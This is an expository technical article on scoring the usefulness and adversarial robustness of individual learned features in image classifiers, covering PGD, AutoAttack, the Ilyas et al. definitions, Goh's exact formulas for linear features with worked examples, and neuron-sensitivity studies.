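# Measuring how useful and how robust individual learned features are in trained networks

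## What usefulness and robustness of a feature mean

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". In a modern neural network, a stack of layers first turns the image into a vector, often of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A linear classifier, called the head, then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The last layer before the head is called the penultimate layer. Each number in the vector is the value of a feature, which is a function from images to real numbers.

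Features differ in how well they predict the label on ordinary images and in how easily a small change to the image alters their value. Researchers became interested in the second property because of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they rely on features that predict well but are easily altered. Its definitions of useful and robust features include an attacker, so this section describes the attacker first.

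### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

An attacker who could repaint the whole image could produce any label. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow under a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, common choices are ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale) and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each one by only about 2.3/255, compared with the 8/255 allowed by the ℓ∞ budget.

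The usual way to search for the worst change within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget, take a small step that raises the network's loss, pull the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeat. In the ℓ∞ norm one step is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

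where L is the loss, y the true label, α the step size and Π the projection back into the budget.

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training runs PGD against the current network at each step and updates the weights on the resulting images. One large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the same architecture scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. More data and larger networks have since raised robust accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work estimating that it levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10,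 partly because some attacked images fool people too.

PGD can miss adversarial examples, which makes a network look more robust than it is. One cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, vanishes when the network is extremely confident, so the attack has no gradient to guide it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings to catch such failures. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that flips its label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks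 fail on it. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, the cross-entropy attack alone left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set reduced it to 40.22%. The accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues fell much less, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack remains in wide use. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) ranks it as the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) relies on three of its four attacks. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test, and its settings stay the same whatever the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues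 broke or weakened thirteen published defenses this way, although almost all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate the process. Any claim that a network is robust after its features have been edited must therefore be tested against an attacker who knows about the edit.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and images x from some data distribution. They shift and scale every feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. Without this, doubling a feature's values would double its score.

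A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

A feature's usefulness is the largest ρ for which this holds. When the two classes are equally common, the scaling makes usefulness equal to the correlation coefficient between the feature and the label. Flipping the sign of a feature that correlates negatively with the label makes it useful.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

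E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes within the budget, and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can push the product to. The infimum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate δ for each image. The attack targets this one feature, regardless of the network's final label. The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness.

A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second inequality for any γ ≥ 0. This means the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative. For convenience, a feature whose average correlation under attack is exactly zero also counts as non-robust.

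Suppose an attacker can shift each of two features by 0.2 against the label on every image. The feature with usefulness 0.3 keeps a robust usefulness of 0.1, while the feature with usefulness 0.1 falls to −0.1 and is non-robust. Both have the same sensitivity, which is how far the attacker can move a feature's value, regardless of its relation to the label. If the attacker's budget ε grows until the shift is 0.4, both features are non-robust. A feature's critical radius is the budget at which its robust usefulness reaches zero. Because the definitions sort any set of useful features into robust and non-robust at any ε, this sorting alone is not evidence that the features come in two kinds.

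For a feature deep inside a network, the exact infimum usually can't be computed. Running PGD to minimize y · f(x + δ) gives an estimate, which can overstate the feature's robustness if the attack is weak but can't understate it.

The link from features to the whole classifier is a weighted sum. Ilyas and colleagues write the classifier as

C(x) = sgn( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

with a weight w_f for each feature and a bias b. In a deep network the features in this sum are the activations of the penultimate layer. Ordinary training lowers the loss by putting weight on anything that correlates with the label, robust or not. Under the adversarial loss, weight on a non-robust feature becomes a liability, because the attacker can make that feature argue for the wrong class.

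Later papers vary in their definitions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the formulas to many classes by letting a feature return one number per class and using the number for the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change. The attacker maximizes the loss of the whole network, and a feature is non-robust if it then correlates with a different class. This is a weaker test than an attack on the feature itself, because a feature could pass merely because other parts of the network were easier to attack.

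Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that their formulas don't fully capture the intuition behind them. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its predictive part is perfectly robust. They argue that their experiments rule this out as an explanation for real networks, because a classifier trained on such features would not have generalized as theirs did.

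### Testing the idea through the data

Those experiments change the training images and leave the training procedure alone. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 containing only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image x they picked another training image at random. They then adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the adversarially trained network's penultimate vector for it came close to the vector for x, and gave the result the label of x. The random starting image matters: whatever it contributes outside the matched features has, on average, no relation to the label. As a control they repeated the procedure with a standard network's penultimate layer. They then trained new networks on both datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images, with these accuracies:

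| Training images | Training method | Clean | ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" dataset | standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control from a standard network | standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" dataset gives a network that resists many attacks, which ordinary training on the original images does not. The 48% accuracy at ε = 0.25 holds up under a stronger attack. When Ilyas and colleagues used up to 2,500 PGD steps, accuracy fell by no more than two further percentage points and levelled off at about 48%. The network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, especially at larger perturbation budgets. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy on the attacked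 images was 42.2% at ε = 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. They conclude that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. The name "robust" therefore overstates the dataset's effect, though the difference from the control is real.

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features suffice on their own. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class t, ran 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make a standard network classify the image as t, and then relabelled it t. To a person, the result might look like a photograph of a dog labelled "ship". In one dataset the target was random, so the visible content had almost no relation to the label. In the other, each class was relabelled as the next in a fixed permutation, so the visible content predicted the new label perfectly but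 would mislead a network that relied on it when classifying the real test set.

New networks trained on these images were tested on the original, correctly labelled test set. They reached 63.3% accuracy when the training targets were random and 43.7% when the targets followed the permutation, where guessing gives 10%. On a reduced ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Robust features that leak into the perturbations could explain some of the random-target result, but they cannot easily explain the permutation result, because relying on robust features there leads to the wrong answer.

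A further control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to compute the permuted dataset's perturbations, a new network trained on that dataset scored 5.8% on the true test labels and 65.5% on labels shifted by the same permutation, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. When they used a standard network instead, the new network scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

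Two groups have replicated the result. Crawford and colleagues obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target version on five medical image collections with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and beat chance on all of them. On PathMNIST, the new network scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original images.

But not every adversarial perturbation carries a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues, following an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, built perturbations that fool one network but not others that differ from it only in their random starting weights. Training on those images gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with the permutation, no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause vulnerability, but not that they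 are the only cause.

### From collections of features to single ones

All of these experiments test features in bulk, and none measures the usefulness or robust usefulness of an individual unit. To build the "robust" dataset, Ilyas and colleagues matched the whole penultimate vector at once, using a single distance, and assumed that the features of an adversarially trained network are the robust ones. For the perturbed datasets, they did state a goal for individual features. With random targets, every useful non-robust feature should correlate with the new label, and no other feature should. But they say that the construction only approximates this goal, and they measured the accuracy of a network trained on the resulting dataset.

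The accuracies are therefore compatible with quite different accounts of a network's features. A penultimate layer might contain one group of units that survive attack and another that the attacker can reverse. It could equally contain units whose robust usefulness varies continuously from well above zero to well below it, with adversarial training raising the whole range. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a score for each feature. If there are two kinds, usefulness and robust usefulness at a fixed perturbation budget ε should form two clusters with few features in between, and a modest change in ε should leave most features in the same cluster. If the range is continuous, there will be no gap, and the robust usefulness of individual features will cross zero one after another as ε grows.

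## Exact scores for linear features

When a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, the attacker's best attack has a simple formula, so both scores can be calculated without running PGD. Goh (2019) derived the formula in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. While using it to look for useful non-robust features in real images, he found a weakness in the definition of such features.

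### The formula and the critical radius

Take a vector a with one weight per pixel, and shift the pixel values so that each has mean zero over the data. The weighted sum aᵀx has some standard deviation σ(a), and dividing by it gives a feature with variance one:

f(x) = aᵀx / σ(a)

Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ). The attacker therefore adds y · f(δ) to the score, and this amount doesn't depend on the image. The label doesn't matter either, since a budget that allows δ also allows −δ. The attacker simply looks for the most negative value of aᵀδ, which is −ε‖a‖∗. Here ‖a‖∗ is the dual norm of a, defined as the largest value aᵀδ can take when δ has size one. Averaging over the data gives Goh's formula:

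robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / σ(a)

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and the second is its sensitivity, measured in standard deviations of the feature. Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a, because the attacker does best by moving the image along a. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the feature's usefulness. The formula ignores the minimum and maximum pixel values. These limits can only weaken the attacker, so the true robust usefulness is never lower than the formula gives.

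Setting the result to zero and solving for ε gives the critical radius:

critical radius = E[ y · aᵀx ] / ‖a‖∗

The standard deviation has cancelled out. If the two classes are equally common, μ = E[ y · x ] is half the difference between their average images. Under an ℓ2 budget, the critical radius is the length of μ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between a and μ. It is largest when a points along μ, where it equals half the distance between the class averages. No linear feature stays useful against a larger budget. As a turns away from μ, the critical radius falls smoothly, reaching zero at a right angle. The critical radii of linear features therefore form a continuous range, and a gap between robust and non-robust features can appear only in a subset of them, such as the individual pixels.

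Combining the two formulas gives a third:

robust usefulness = usefulness × (1 − ε / critical radius)

So for a linear feature, usefulness and critical radius together fix the robust usefulness at every budget.

### A worked example

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the attacker have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and let n stand for standard normal noise, drawn independently for each input. The first two inputs are

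x₁ = y + n
x₂ = 0.1y + 0.1n

The second has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the first but a tenth of the scale. In an image, it might be a faint texture that differs between the classes as reliably as a high-contrast shape does.

The standard deviation of x₁ is √2 (about 1.41), so its usefulness is 1/1.41 = 0.71. The attacker can shift it by 0.5, or 0.35 standard deviations, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.35. x₂ also has a usefulness of 0.71, but its standard deviation is only 0.14, so the same shift is 3.54 standard deviations and lowers its robust usefulness to −2.83. This score can fall below −1, unlike an ordinary correlation, because the scaling to variance one uses the clean data. The critical radii are 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂.

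Now add a third input that carries no information about the label:

x₃ = 0.1n

The feature x₁ + 10x₃ equals y plus two independent noise terms of variance one, so its standard deviation is √3 and its usefulness is 0.58. Its weight vector, (1, 10), has a Euclidean length of 10.05, so the attacker can shift the feature by about 5, or 2.90 standard deviations. The table also includes x₁ + 10x₂, the best linear classifier when x₁ and x₂ are the only inputs.

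| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.5 | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.71 | −2.83 | 0.1 |
| x₁ + 10x₃ | 0.58 | −2.32 | 0.1 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 0.82 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

x₂ and x₁ + 10x₃ are both useful, non-robust features by the definition. The mixture's lower usefulness doesn't show that it is a mixture, since 0.1y + 0.14n, a slightly noisier version of x₂, has almost exactly the same scores. Testing other budgets doesn't distinguish the two either, because usefulness and critical radius already determine the result at every budget.

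Yet x₂ and the mixture are vulnerable for different reasons. In x₂, the attacker reverses the signal that predicts the label. In the mixture, the attacker uses nearly the whole budget to move x₃ by 0.50, and moves x₁, the part that predicts the label, by only 0.05. A classifier could therefore become robust without losing accuracy by dropping x₃.

Either x₁ or x₂ alone classifies 84% of clean examples correctly, while x₁ + 10x₂ classifies 92% correctly, so dropping x₂ lowers clean accuracy by 8 percentage points. Ordinary training therefore favors putting ten times as much weight on x₂, the fragile input, as on x₁, the robust one.

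### How adversarial training weights the features

The same algebra simplifies adversarial training. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a linear classifier's worst-case loss is its ordinary loss with every example's margin, y · aᵀx, reduced by ε times a norm of the weights. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, and the norm used to limit the attack determines the kind of penalty.

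Under an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty can remove features altogether. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) treats each pixel of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as a feature. It measures a pixel's usefulness by |E[ y · xᵢ ]|, without dividing by the standard deviation. For a single pixel, this score is exactly the critical radius. The standard classifier used both weakly and strongly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels below a threshold set by ε. When the researchers trained standard classifiers on only the most correlated pixels and then included weaker ones, adding pixels beyond a certain point raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

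Under an ℓ2 budget the weights shrink gradually instead. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, for which the best standard classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. For a slightly relaxed version of the adversarial problem and small enough budgets, they proved that training still learns the correct μ but replaces the variance s² along each principal direction of the data with

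½s² + 1/λ + √( s²/λ + ¼s⁴ )

where λ falls as the budget grows. This inflates small variances proportionally more than large ones, which takes weight away from low-variance directions. With x₁ and x₂ as the inputs, the standard classifier weights x₂ ten times as heavily as x₁. At λ = 10 the formula reduces the ratio to about 0.9. The fragile input loses most of its influence but never drops out.

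A sharp division between the features a robust classifier keeps and those it discards may come from the attacker's norm, even when the features vary continuously.

Tanner and colleagues also examined how much the features must differ for adversarial training to matter. Their model divides the inputs into blocks, each with its own variance and its own importance for the label. With a single block and plenty of data, adversarial training changed neither clean nor robust error. With two blocks that were equally useful but unequally robust, protecting the less robust block left fewer correctly classified examples that an attacker could flip, but it caused more errors on clean data. They found a similar trade-off when the variances fell steadily from one feature to the next, following a power law. The trade-off therefore requires features that differ in robustness, but they don't have to fall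 into two groups.

### The scores of truck and frog images

Goh applied his formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are fixed pixel patterns at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the images vary along them. In photographs, the patterns with the most variation tend to be smooth and broad, and those with the least are fine, high-frequency detail.

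He plotted the logarithm of each vector's usefulness against the logarithm of σ(a)/‖a‖, his measure of robustness under an ℓ2 attack. For a singular vector of length one, σ(a)/‖a‖ is the spread of the images along that vector. High-frequency vectors were both less useful and less robust. He wrote that useful but non-robust features seemed "conspicuously absent".

Since the critical radius is usefulness multiplied by σ(a)/‖a‖, its logarithm is the sum of the two plotted quantities. Each budget is therefore a diagonal line on the plot that separates robust features from non-robust ones. Increasing the budget moves the line, and the robust features it passes become non-robust. High-frequency vectors score low on both quantities, so their critical radii are especially small.

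The plot covers one pair of classes and one way of dividing the images into features. It doesn't show that truck and frog images lack useful non-robust features, because such a feature can be spread over many singular vectors.

### Building useful non-robust features

Goh built a useful, non-robust feature by combining many weak ones, an idea from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. He took all the singular vectors below a chosen level of robustness, flipped the sign of any that correlated negatively with the label, and added them up. Each vector predicts the label only weakly, but their noise partly cancels in the sum, which makes the combined feature useful. Goh considered this feature the closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

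An example shows why it works. Suppose there are 100 inputs of the form 0.01y + 0.1n, each with its own noise n. Each input alone has a usefulness of 0.10 and a critical radius of 0.01. When they are summed, the signals add up to y but the noise grows only to a standard deviation of 1, so usefulness rises to 0.71. The sum's weight vector has length 10, so its ℓ2 critical radius is 0.1 and its robust usefulness at a budget of 0.5 is −2.83. All three of the sum's scores are exactly those of x₂.

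Each of the 100 inputs is a weak feature when scored separately, but their sum is a strong, fragile one. The sum's robustness also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change all 100 inputs at once, so the sum has the same critical radius as each input, 0.01, even though it is more useful.

Goh's second construction is the mixture from the worked example. He interpolated between a robust, useful vector and a non-robust, useless one,

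(1 − α) · a_non-robust + α · a_robust

and rescaled the result. For suitable values of α the mixture is useful and non-robust by the definition, although neither ingredient is. He called this a flaw in the definition, since a feature could qualify through contamination "rather than something more fundamental".

### The original authors' reply

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that mixtures can't account for their experiments. They used the permuted-label dataset, in which each image carries the label of the attack's target class. They reasoned that if the attacked network had relied on mixtures, the attack would have flipped only the useless, fragile part. The robust part would still match the old class, so a new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and would fail on the original test set. But the new networks did generalize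 to that test set.

We can check this on the worked example. With two classes, the permutation swaps the labels. Suppose the original classifier relies on x₁ + 10x₃. An attack with budget 0.5 moves x₁ by 0.05 and x₃ by 0.50 towards the opposite class. In the relabelled data, x₃ predicts the new label almost perfectly, while x₁ still predicts the old one. The best linear classifier for these data puts a weight of about 50 on x₃ and about −1 on x₁. On the original examples, x₃ is noise again and the weight on x₁ has the wrong sign, so accuracy is 43%, below the 50% from guessing.

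If the original classifier relies on x₁ + 10x₂ instead, the attack reverses x₂, whose average moves from 0.1 on the side of the old label to 0.4 on the side of the new one. The new classifier learns that x₂ goes with the new label, and this is also how x₂ relates to the true label in the original data. The same calculation gives these accuracies:

| The original classifier relies on | Accuracy on original data after training on swapped labels |
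|---|---|
| x₁ | 16% |
| x₁ + 10x₃ | 43% |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 77% |
| x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₃ | 64% |

The reply holds in the example, where mixtures alone do worse than guessing and a fragile input that itself predicts the label does much better. But in the last row, the original classifier also gives x₃ ten times the weight of x₁, and the new one still beats guessing comfortably. Generalization from the permuted labels therefore shows that some of a network's non-robust features are predictive in their own right, but not that all of them are, or which ones.

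The first row shows why the reply depends on permuted labels rather than random ones. The critical radius of x₁ is 1, so an attack with budget 0.5 can't reverse it, and a classifier trained on swapped labels learns it backwards. If the targets are random, x₁ is initially unrelated to the target, and the attack gives it a slight positive correlation. A new classifier then learns x₁ in the correct direction and scores 84% on the original data, even though no non-robust feature is involved. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a separate comment, estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in a random-target experiment.

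Theory for small neural networks leads to a similar distinction. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal training examples. They showed that the decision boundary learned from mislabelled adversarial examples is the sum of two terms, one from the mislabelled images and one from the perturbations. The perturbation term always agrees with the original classifier. With random labels and enough data, it outweighs the image term for most test inputs. For swapped labels, they also had to assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is close to the point in dispute. A second paper by the same group, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops the near-orthogonality condition but requires very wide networks. The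 case against mixtures therefore still rests mainly on the experiments.

Gaussian examples like this one can show what the definition permits, but they are a poor guide to how image classifiers behave. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a case in which a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker still reaches perfect accuracy on clean Gaussian data, even when the attack has left almost all the training data mislabelled. Adversarial training does not have this effect on CIFAR-10.

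Goh agreed that the experiments distinguish ensembles from mixtures, which surprised him because the definition doesn't. He left finding one that does as an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it was important. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still lists how to find the features that are both useful and non-robust as a key question. In the worked example, at least, comparing features with one another separates x₂ from the mixture x₁ + 10x₃, which scoring each feature alone fails to do. To someone who already knows x₁, the mixture adds nothing about the label, whereas x₂ raises accuracy from 84% to 92%.

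## Scoring neurons and channels in deep networks

A neuron in the penultimate layer is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so the exact formula for linear features does not apply, but running PGD against the neuron still gives an estimate of its robust usefulness. The published neuron-level scores depart from this procedure. Some use an attack on the whole network, some leave out the label, and one does not change the image. As a result, papers whose results seem to conflict about what adversarial training does to neurons are often measuring different things.

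### A procedure for one neuron

1. Standardize the neuron. Record its activation a(x) on clean images, half from the class of interest and half from the other classes, and compute the mean m and standard deviation s. The feature is z(x) = (a(x) − m) / s. Keep m and s fixed from here on.
2. Fix a class and a sign. Set y = +1 for images of the chosen class and y = −1 for the rest. If z correlates negatively with y on the training images, flip the sign of z.
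3. Measure usefulness by averaging y · z(x) over held-out images, again half from each group.
4. Attack the neuron. For each held-out image, run PGD with y · z(x) in place of the network's loss, stepping in the direction that lowers it. Repeat from several starting points and keep the lowest value of y · z.
5. Average these lowest values to get the robust usefulness at budget ε.
6. Repeat for a range of budgets. The critical radius is where the average crosses zero.

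Balanced sampling keeps the usefulness scale meaningful. Without it, even a neuron that perfectly separated one class from the other nine could not have a usefulness above 0.6.

Suppose a neuron for "truck" has m = 0.5 and s = 0.8. On a truck image its activation is 2.1, so y · z is 2.0, and an attack that lowers the activation to 0.9 reduces this to 0.5. On a frog image the activation is 0.1, so y · z is 0.5, and an attack that raises the activation to 1.7 reduces this to −1.5. The average over the two images falls from 1.25 to −0.5. (Over a full dataset, the clean average can't exceed 1.)

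For a linear feature, robust usefulness decreases linearly as ε grows. For a neuron, the decrease can be nonlinear because the gradient differs between images and changes during an attack. The initial rate of decrease is the average dual norm of the gradient ∇ₓa(x), divided by s, but finding the ε at which robust usefulness reaches zero requires running attacks at larger budgets.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because each neuron needs two attacks per image, one to find the lowest activation it can reach and one to find the highest. The same two values serve for every class, but a layer of 512 neurons still needs 1,024 attacks per image at each budget. A single attack on the network's loss changes all 512 activations at once and takes about a thousandth of the computation. However, it can understate how far an attacker could move a given neuron, as can the whole-network attack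 in Mouton and colleagues' definition.

The neuron-targeted attack works on large networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on single neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, to see what the neurons respond to. They did not compute usefulness scores.

### How far activations move under attack

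The cheaper route is to attack the network's loss and record what happens to each feature. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, measured the distortion

d = (z − z*)²

where z and z* are the feature's normalized values before and after a PGD attack, and averaged it over all features in a layer. The normalized values come from batch normalization, a step inside the network that rescales each feature to mean zero and variance one. As in the definition of usefulness, this keeps a feature's scale from affecting its score.

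Li and colleagues compared standard networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks trained on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of size ε. In both kinds of network, distortion grew from layer to layer. Adversarial training reduced it, but they judged that the features were still not very robust, which is consistent with the accuracies on CIFAR-10. The FGSM-trained network scored 85.3% against FGSM but only 10.4% against projected gradient descent (PGD), while the standard network scored 2.6% against PGD.

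Adding the distortion to the training loss raised accuracy against PGD to 34.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 6.1% to 91.7% on MNIST. The training attack was still FGSM, so the gain came from the distortion term. However, the evaluation used at most 20 steps of PGD and no attack designed for the new loss.

A layer average can hide large differences between neurons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, gave each channel its own score:

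neuron sensitivity = average over images of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / dim F(x)

Here F(x) is the channel's feature map, x′ is the attacked image, and dim F(x) is the number of positions in the map. The score is the mean absolute change per position. The label affects the score only through the attack.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The standard network's accuracy was 91.1% on clean images and 0.1% under PGD attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 37.2% for the adversarially trained network. In the layers they plotted, neurons across the whole ranking were less sensitive in the adversarially trained network. They found the same with Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes.

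The raw score depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be used to compare layers. For that purpose they divided each change by the size of the clean activation, ‖F(x)‖₁, and called the result the sensitivity ratio. These are the ratios for three late stages of VGG-16:

| Stage | Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th convolution | standard | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
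| 10th convolution | adversarial | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 13th convolution | standard | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 13th convolution | adversarial | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| ReLU after the 13th | standard | 7.36 | 15.06 | 15.83 |
| ReLU after the 13th | adversarial | 0.82 | 4.03 | 8.24 |

At the 13th convolution, perturbations at the smallest budget, 1/255, change the standard network's activations by more than the activations' own size. In the adversarially trained network, the change is about a tenth of the activations' size. As the budget increases, this relative change grows roughly in proportion in the adversarially trained network, as it would for a linear feature, but levels off in the standard network. The difference between the two networks therefore shrinks from a factor of about ten at 1/255 to about three at 8/255.

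The jump in the last two rows must come from the denominator, which becomes very small when most of a channel's clean activations are zero. Zhang and colleagues concluded from these rows that ReLU layers amplify the attack, but a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can't increase the difference between two activations.

They also reported a prominent gap in sensitivity between the top 10% of neurons in a layer and the rest. This gap is not evidence that the neurons form robust and non-robust groups. The score is in raw activation units, so a channel can rank high merely because its activations are large. Without a measure of usefulness, it is also impossible to tell which neurons an attacker would reverse.

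### Stabilizing the most sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether attacks work through the sensitive neurons. They used PGD to push images toward a chosen class, then multiplied each penultimate activation by its weight for that class to measure the neuron's contribution to the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution averaged 0.43 over the ten classes. This correlation is moderate, as one would expect when the sensitivity score doesn't include the weights of the head. Attacks aimed at different classes disturbed largely the same neurons in early layers but different ones in late layers.

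The sensitive neurons also matter for clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor below one, clean accuracy collapsed at a factor of about 0.7, while scaling randomly chosen other neurons the same way had little effect. At 0.95, clean accuracy was similar for both groups, but suppressing the sensitive neurons gave better accuracy under attack. They took this to show that the sensitive neurons carry strong information about the class. But the control neurons were not matched for activation size, so part of the effect may come from scaling down the channels with the largest outputs.

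Their training method, Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, leaves the neurons in place and penalizes their movement. It starts from a standard network, picks the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each of the later layers, and fine-tunes those layers with the loss

adversarial training loss + λ · (total sensitivity of the selected neurons)

On VGG-16 they selected neurons in the last six convolutional layers and set λ to 5. To test whether the choice of neurons matters, they also stabilized all neurons and a random 10%:

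| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Stabilizing the most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Stabilizing all neurons | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Stabilizing a random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |

Choosing the sensitive neurons beat choosing at random by about four percentage points, but the gain over adversarial training alone was only 2.2 points, and 1.6 on ImageNet. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradients did less damage than PGD, which is some evidence that the gain isn't an artifact of vanishing gradients. However, PGD ran for only ten steps, and none of the attacks was adapted to the method.

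### Worst-case information in a single neuron

A change in activation matters only if it destroys information. A neuron could move a long way on every image and still distinguish the images just as well. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, avoids this problem. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, defined the vulnerability of a feature g as

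vulnerability = I(X; g(X)) − min over X′ of I(X′; g(X′))

The first term is the information that the feature's value carries about the input image. The second is the information that remains after the worst attack that moves each image by at most ε. For example, a neuron that is on for half of all images carries 1 bit. If an attacker can switch it on for another 30% of images, it is on for 80% and carries 0.72 bits. If the attacker can switch it on for every image, it carries 0 bits.

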